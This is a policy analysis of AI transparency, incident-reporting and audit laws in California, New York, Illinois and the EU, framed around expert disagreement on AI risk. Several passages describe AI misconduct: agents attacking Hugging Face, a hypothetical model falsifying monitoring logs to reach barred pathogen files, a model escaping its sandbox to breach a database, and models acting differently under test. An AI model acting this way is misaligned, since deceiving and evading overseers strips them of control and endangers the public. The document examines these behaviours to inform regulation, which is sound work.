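# Transparency and Evidence-Gathering Mandates as a Response to Expert Disagreement about AI

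## The choice between gathering evidence and setting limits

An evidence-gathering mandate legally requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to produce or share information about risk, but does not itself forbid any model or use. California enacted one in 2025 as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes reporting duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. The main alternative is a substantive limit, a rule that forbids, caps or sets conditions on the development or release of a model. Legislators have mostly left such limits for later, and a common explanation is that leading scientists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. It is unclear whether the disagreement caused that choice. It is also unclear whether the information from mandates can settle the disagreement, or whether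 governments are only deferring decisions while the models grow more capable.

### What scientists expect and what companies know

The disagreement extends to the field's leading researchers. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields at once, so he thinks no system could suddenly appear and dominate humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24 that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is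 safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards.

Bengio told CBS News that he expects serious danger soon and worries that society is not ready for it (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, November 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have warned that AI may escape human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, decline to give odds because they think estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful" without past data to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them among the researchers and politicians who want strong evidence before government commits itself.

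A legislator who reads summaries of expert opinion finds the same spread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, looked at risks for which evidence is growing but incomplete, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts think these risks are decades away, and others think harm on a societal scale could arise within months. The report attributes this gap to disagreement about how capable current models are (for example, how well they reason about science) and how far those capabilities translate into danger (for example, whether that reasoning would help someone build a weapon).

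Companies hold much of the information that bears on both disputes. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that much of this stays undisclosed. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of public transparency on which large developers averaged 31% for information about how they reduce risks and 15% for information about the effects of their models in use.

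Some of the evidence may never have been written down. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers ordinarily advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may read the record to a jury. A company that follows this advice has less to disclose, and it benefits from that under a purely voluntary system. This is perhaps the strongest practical argument for making disclosure compulsory, and it holds whichever scientists turn out to be right.

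### Four instruments, and how they differ from limits

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Three of the instruments below are process rules that produce information. The if-then commitment can be either kind.

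| Instrument | What the developer must do | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Write down information about its models and safeguards, and publish it or hand it to an authority | A company publishes its assessment of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Incident disclosure | Notify an authority or the public after a specified kind of harmful or dangerous event | A company tells a state office that its model broke into another firm's database |
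| Testing access | Give people outside the company permission and technical means to evaluate a model | Independent researchers probe a model's hacking ability without risking a ban from the service |
| If-then commitment | Put stated safeguards in place, or stop work, if a model shows a stated capability | If a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, the company must tighten security and monitor use |
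| Substantive limit | Refrain from building or releasing a model, or meet conditions that the law sets | A statute bars the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon |

A requirement to gather evidence can differ only slightly from a substantive limit. Casper and colleagues recommend 15 measures, one of which would require companies to document whether they have a procedure for shutting their systems down and what that procedure is. A company with no procedure could comply by writing that it has none. If the law instead required a working procedure before release, that would be a substantive limit.

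Testing access needs legal protection because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose their account or face legal action. Technical access is often not the obstacle, since most major models are already available to the public in some form. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith testing like the one security researchers have for ordinary software.

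If-then commitments began as company policy. Bengio and colleagues describe them as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold, and summarise several published examples. The OpenAI version current in 2025 required the company to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" tier, until its safeguards met a matching standard. Meta's policy was to withhold any model it rated "High". The legal character of these commitments depends on who writes the terms. A statute that requires a company to publish its own thresholds creates a reporting duty, however strict the thresholds are. If the legislature sets both the capability threshold and the consequence, it has enacted a substantive limit that takes effect only when a model meets the condition.

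### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Most recent arguments for evidence-gathering mandates start from what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma. Governments commissioned this series of reports, chaired by Bengio, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It summarises research without recommending policies. The dilemma is that governments may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act early, on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened or become impossible to prevent.

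The dilemma goes beyond ordinary scientific uncertainty, which tends to shrink over time. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities that improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years and evidence about risk is slow to collect. Test performance before release also does not reliably predict behaviour in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. So the evidence arrives late and may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Kapoor and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people who disagree about how much proof a regulator needs could evidently work on the same description of the problem.

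The dilemma is sharper for loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes its probability as "particularly contested". It also warns that if progress is extremely rapid, and if models commonly behave well in training while pursuing other aims, a government that waits until the risk is clear may not have time for the technical and institutional work needed to respond. Experts dispute both conditions, so they disagree about how long governments can safely wait as well as about the danger itself.

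Casper and colleagues propose a way to resolve this choice, based on process rules being less burdensome than substantive limits. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive limit, though not always a decisive one. But it strengthens the case for process rules, because a duty to gather evidence is more valuable when less is known. If a government requires registration of models above some spending or computing threshold and sets the threshold badly, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms. They consider that burden negligible compared with the risks in question.

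This seems right as a comparison of direct costs, but it leaves out a political risk. Legislatures have limited time and attention, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves stress that early choices in technology policy tend to persist. A weak disclosure law could become entrenched just as a weak safety rule could, and its sponsors might consider the issue settled. Whether that happens is an empirical question, separate from how little the paperwork costs.

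Bommasani and colleagues call their version of the approach "trust but verify". Because developers understand their own technology best, the law lets them design their safeguards but requires disclosure that outsiders can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how SB 53 divides the work. Companies choose and carry out their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain power to verify companies' claims about risks and how well the safeguards work. The stated aim is to ease the evidence dilemma by informing later policy.

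Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone is insufficient, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. The design therefore depends on verification, which needs skilled people who do not work for AI companies, and they are scarce. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report and co-led the California study, was at Anthropic by the time the Carnegie report appeared, and a member of its advisory group was at OpenAI. These affiliations show how small the pool of experts is, though they do not discredit the work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the reporting frameworks were too new for anyone to be certain how useful they were.

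### Three possible results

If a mandate produces the information it was designed to produce, the most ambitious result would be that experts who gave incompatible estimates converge because of what they learned. Showing this would require estimates from comparable people on the same question before and after the disclosures, and some reason to attribute the change to the disclosures rather than to other events.

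Whether experts are likely to converge depends on what they disagree about. Test results can narrow a dispute over what an existing model can do, but they help much less with a dispute about systems that nobody has built. Even after a dramatic event, both sides can accept the facts and keep their views of what those facts imply. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments used to run untrusted software. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports him as saying that the agents did what their makers designed them to do, and that better security could have prevented the trouble. Ziosi and co-authors, by contrast, list unauthorised access to external databases among the signs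 that formerly hypothetical risks have become documented ones.

A less demanding result is for the experts to support the same measure while keeping their different estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that one scientist puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, and that a precaution would remove the risk entirely. If both weigh cost against expected loss, both should favour the precaution if it costs less than a thousandth of the loss it prevents, and reject it if it costs more than a tenth. Their disagreement matters only for measures whose cost falls between those limits. A long halt to frontier development might well fall in that range. Better isolation of test environments would probably fall below it, and LeCun's own diagnosis of the July attack is an argument for such isolation. He may still not support a legal standard, since he also fears that large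 companies will shape regulation to keep out new competitors.

Agreement to gather evidence does not count as this kind of success, because it existed before SB 53. In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before government adopts highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues criticised their proposals as too vague to work and objected that five of the authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Yet both groups endorsed incident reporting and model testing.

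The remaining possibility is that a government sets a limit while experts are still divided. A transparency or evidence-gathering mandate would help by documenting a capability that a statute can name, or by training officials to read safety evaluations. Governments have acted over strong opposition before. The United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968 despite resistance from car makers, and in a 1984 poll 65% of Americans still opposed laws that made people wear them. But the opponents were an industry and much of the public, not half of the leading engineers.

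### When a mandate only postpones

A mandate merely postpones a decision on limits if it produces none of these results while models gain the capabilities that a limit would have addressed, and if the law has no default rule. A default rule sets out what happens if the required evidence is never produced or remains disputed. For example, it might bar a developer from selling a model until the developer has shown that the model meets a standard, or it might impose a temporary restriction on a set date unless the legislature votes otherwise. Without a default rule, developers are free to continue while a dispute is unresolved.

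The absence of a limit after an evidence-gathering mandate is weak evidence that the mandate delayed one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda written for a frontier AI company, describes two options for any given risk, which are to address it now or to defer it until more evidence about the relevant capabilities is available. Deferral has advantages, because the worry may prove unfounded or the evidence may suggest a better remedy. If a government examines the evidence and decides against a limit, it has still made a decision, and the mandate that led to it has served its purpose. The mandate also did not delay a limit if none could have passed without it.

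Deferring limits is reasonable only if the time from first warning to serious harm is longer than the time a government needs to respond. If a reporting system gives six months' notice to a legislature that needs two years to act, the decision will come too late, even if every report is accurate. The same research agenda rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where harms are severe. Its case for deferring action on some risks relies on the premise that capabilities do not usually jump if investment grows smoothly, though it allows that the overall pace of progress may accelerate.

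Tobacco shows how limits can be postponed. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964. The first regulation, in 1966, was a disclosure rule that required one line on the packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues recount that the tobacco companies had lobbied for this line in place of a stronger warning, while supporting research organisations that called for more studies. The label was accurate and compliance was easy to check, but the label left out most of what the companies knew.

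## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose

The text of a disclosure law limits what people can learn from it by setting which companies it covers, what they must write down and who may read it, but it doesn't determine what companies will report. California's SB 53, much of which New York and Illinois later copied, became law in September 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before.

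### What developers in California must publish

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later rounds of training, as well as computing the developer intends to use, so the law can apply before a model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but the civil penalties do not apply to them.

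SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten subjects, including their thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models they run only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, but a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes promises that were once voluntary enforceable while they remain in the framework. A company can weaken them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

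Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, which say little about the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers may publish the report on the same day as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to examine the claims before release.

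SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that a company keeps for its own use, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office therefore learns only what the company has committed to assess in its own framework.

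### Which incidents developers must report

The duty to report incidents depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result;
2. actual harm from a catastrophic risk;
3. "loss of control of a frontier model", if this kills or injures someone;
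4. deception by a frontier model, if it uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

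Suppose a company uses a new model to maintain its own software. The model falsifies the logs that a monitoring program reads, and for a week it works undetected on files about pathogen design that the company had barred it from accessing. The company would very probably have to report this under the fourth part of the definition even though nobody was harmed, because the model deceived its developer outside any test and the files concern a possible biological weapon.

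Suppose a model being tested for hacking ability escapes its sealed environment, breaks into another firm's database and causes $20 million in damage, without deceiving its developer. On the most natural reading, the developer has no duty to report this, because the model's own weights are secure, nobody is injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. The case resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said that attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting either, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. If a foreign spy service stole a model's weights, the theft would become reportable under the first part only once it led to death or injury.

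The first three parts of the definition apply only after serious harm, so only the fourth can give early warning. But someone must judge whether an episode of deception "demonstrates" a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is close to what the experts disagree about. A safety team that shares Bengio's view may report an episode that a team sharing LeCun's view would honestly classify as a software fault. The number of reports would partly depend on the opinions of the people filing them.

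A frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to OES. SB 53 does not define discovery, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to settle on a definition. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than OES. The standard report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to attach logs or explain the cause.

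Employees are a second source of information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or independent scientists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation. The law defines an incident more broadly for deciding which staff are protected than for deciding what companies must report. The broader definition includes theft of weights that causes only a loss of property, so an employee who guards the weights can be protected even where the company would have no duty to report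 a theft.

### Who can read the results

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, except for redacted parts. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the incident reports and the summaries about internal use, both of which are exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers do not have to disclose the full risk assessments, the test data behind them, or any event below the reporting threshold.

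OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not provide for sharing the summaries about internal use in this way, and only staff with a "specific need to know" may read them. These summaries are probably the most relevant evidence for a dispute about loss of control, because they concern unreleased systems that may be more capable than anything on sale.

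Beginning on January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not separately require OES to publish this report. Beginning on the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar report on employee disclosures.

A scientist trying to resolve the disagreement could use some of this material. The public summaries could change someone's mind about whether a current model gives real help to a novice weapon-maker, if the company describes its tests well enough. However, companies choose their own tests and thresholds, so results from different developers may not be comparable. The aggregate figures would be harder to use, because a reader cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate without knowing how many models were running and for how long. A count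 of zero could mean that models are safe, that companies missed the incidents, or that the incidents fell below the threshold. Officials may also have to remove most of the detail to keep a report anonymous, because there are so few frontier developers.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the National Law Review, critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. To enforce this substantive limit, a court would have had to decide whether a model's risk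 was unreasonable while leading scientists disagreed about the size of that risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in a memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement, Senate Bill 8828, on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law firm Cooley compares the two versions in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and shows that the amendment removed the ban on deployment and a requirement for annual independent audits. An earlier amendment had removed protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New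 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers. The table compares the three laws, using bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

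| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Published framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
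| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | Removed before the final text | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
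| Aggregate report | Annually from January 1, 2027 | Annually from January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029, then annually |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | None | Removed before the final text | None |

All three states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident for company reports. Officials in New York and Illinois therefore learn of the same kinds of incident sooner, because their deadlines are shorter, but the database break-in described above would go unreported in all three states. New York's office has more power to address this gap. It may consider additional reporting or publication rules without new legislation, and it may share the summaries about internal use with other government bodies. In New York and Illinois, the annual reports must also include any recommended changes to the law, so officials can use them to formally propose a limit.

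Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

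However, the audit tests for compliance. An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and met its disclosure duties, and assesses its internal controls, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. State officials also receive the audit report with redactions, so the statute guarantees the full version only to the auditor and the company. A clean audit would make the company's published summaries more credible to outside scientists, but it would not show whether the tests behind them were good.

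New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. To meet this condition, a company only has to file its names, addresses, major owners and contacts and pay a share of the administrative costs. None of the three laws restricts a model by default when evidence about its risks is missing or disputed. A large developer that publishes no risk assessment faces a fine. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold.

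### What the laws leave to officials

In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer and co-authors identify three difficult choices for California: which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to triage incident information. They expect the state's early choices to shape how it manages AI risk for years.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify this. A computing threshold makes coverage reasonably predictable for companies, but it excludes smaller models that may also be dangerous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration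 by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. The required annual review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition may affect what the state learns more than the computing threshold does.

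The right level of detail is harder to settle. A general framework is easy to comply with and gives outsiders little to check, while a detailed one may go out of date within months. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That speed is a good reason to keep technical standards out of statutes, but a weaker reason for vague frameworks, since companies can revise their own documents whenever they like.

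Triage matters because OES must review every incident report from a developer, may review reports from the public, and has no express power under SB 53 to demand logs or inspect a model. The "trust but verify" approach depends on government checking what companies claim, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports the objection. The Carnegie paper itself says that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state has since enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verifiers and AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading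 AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's advisers have also proposed wider incident reporting.

A federal rule could reduce the information California receives. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) may accept a federal reporting standard as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state. New York has the same provision but requires developers to send copies of their federal filings to its state office. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

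## What the EU AI Act requires for models with systemic risk

The European Union also depends on developers to report on their own models, but its law requires them to reduce the risks they find and lets a regulator take a model off the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes these duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and supply them in Europe, wherever those companies are based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the providers. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on sale when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

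### How a model enters the category

Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Comparing models this way is difficult, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is one-tenth of California's threshold, and the EU applies no revenue test.

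A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computation for a large training run in advance, so the notice may arrive well before release. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The presumption is therefore a modest default that requires the company to argue for an exemption when nobody knows what a large new model can do.

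The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The criteria include the model's size, capabilities and number of users. The threshold may change, since the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

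### One model's path through the duties

A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in Europe must notify the Commission, even though the model is too small for SB 53. It must also meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of these duties. The company must document the model's training, testing and test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the systemic-risk category.

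The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four further duties for models with systemic risk:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
3. track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
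4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 requires companies to reduce risks as well as gather evidence about them. If testing showed that a model could guide a novice through part of making a chemical weapon, a large developer under SB 53 could summarise that result and release the model anyway, provided it had followed its own framework. Under Article 55, the developer would also have to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests and monitoring how customers use it.

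The duty to mitigate is a substantive limit, but Article 55 does not state how much risk may remain. A light safeguard would satisfy someone who thinks the model adds little to what a chemistry textbook offers, but not someone who expects mass casualties. The AI Office would have to take a position on that dispute whenever it judged a company's safeguards.

The EU's definition of a serious incident differs from California's critical safety incident in what it leaves out. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law after its July 2026 revision, gives the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

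- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU definition, a single death counts as a serious incident, and property damage can count at far less than $1 billion. The $20 million database break-in, which falls below California's reporting threshold, might well count as serious harm to property in the EU, if the Act covers models under test at all. The model that falsified logs would meet California's definition but not the EU's, because the falsification had not yet led to any harm. California's definition is therefore better suited to early warning of deception, while the EU's is better suited to recording smaller harms.

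### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 55 is less than a page long, so companies needed guidance on how to comply with it. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary code, whose safety chapter appeared in July 2025 as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the three working groups behind it, expected serious danger soon, but the chapter does not turn that expectation into a numerical limit because it lets companies set most of the thresholds themselves.

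A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must write a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The framework explains how the company will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

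For each of these four risks, the company defines measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level. For cyberattack, the lowest tier might cover models that can exploit known software flaws. The next might cover models that can complete an attack on a poorly defended company network, and the highest might cover those that can do the same to a well-defended network. The company then sets acceptance criteria, which determine whether the risk at each tier is acceptable once safeguards are in place. These criteria must include a safety margin, since tests may understate a capability and safeguards may fail.

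A signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as strengthening safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. This is an if-then commitment that comes closer to a default rule than anything in the three state laws, because a company that cannot justify its conclusion is not supposed to proceed. The weakness is that the company writes the tiers, sets the criteria and judges the result.

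Signatories must submit a Model Report to the AI Office before they place a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. In the report, the company describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and justifies its decision to proceed. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement could be especially useful when experts disagree, because the company has to name in advance the evidence that would change its conclusion. The company must update the report if it has reason to think that the justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. But it does not need the AI Office's approval, so it can release the model as soon as it has submitted the report.

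Most outside scientists will not see these reports. The Act protects trade secrets and other information that companies provide, and signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The European regulator can learn much more about a model than California's can, but the public may learn less than in California.

Samwald and colleagues also replace "without undue delay" with fixed periods for reporting serious incidents, each starting when the company learns that its model was involved.

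| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

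The company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects the cause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give users a way to report them.

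The five-day rule fills a gap in California's law by requiring signatories to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. However, *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so two companies might classify the same breach differently. Companies also have reason to worry that a report will be held against them. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

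### Who signed, and what signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

Meta still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55 for any model it supplies in Europe. Signing the Code affects how a company proves compliance. Signatories may rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Other companies must show the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory is still open to challenge, because the Act gives a legal presumption of conformity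 only to companies that follow a harmonised standard.

A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore faces more uncertainty and perhaps gains more flexibility. It could propose a different method of managing risk, without tiers or a Model Report, and argue that it works just as well. The Commission would then have to judge the method on its merits, with much less guidance from the text.

### Powers to demand, evaluate, restrict and fine

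Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand that a provider hand over the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through a programming interface, or access to its source code.

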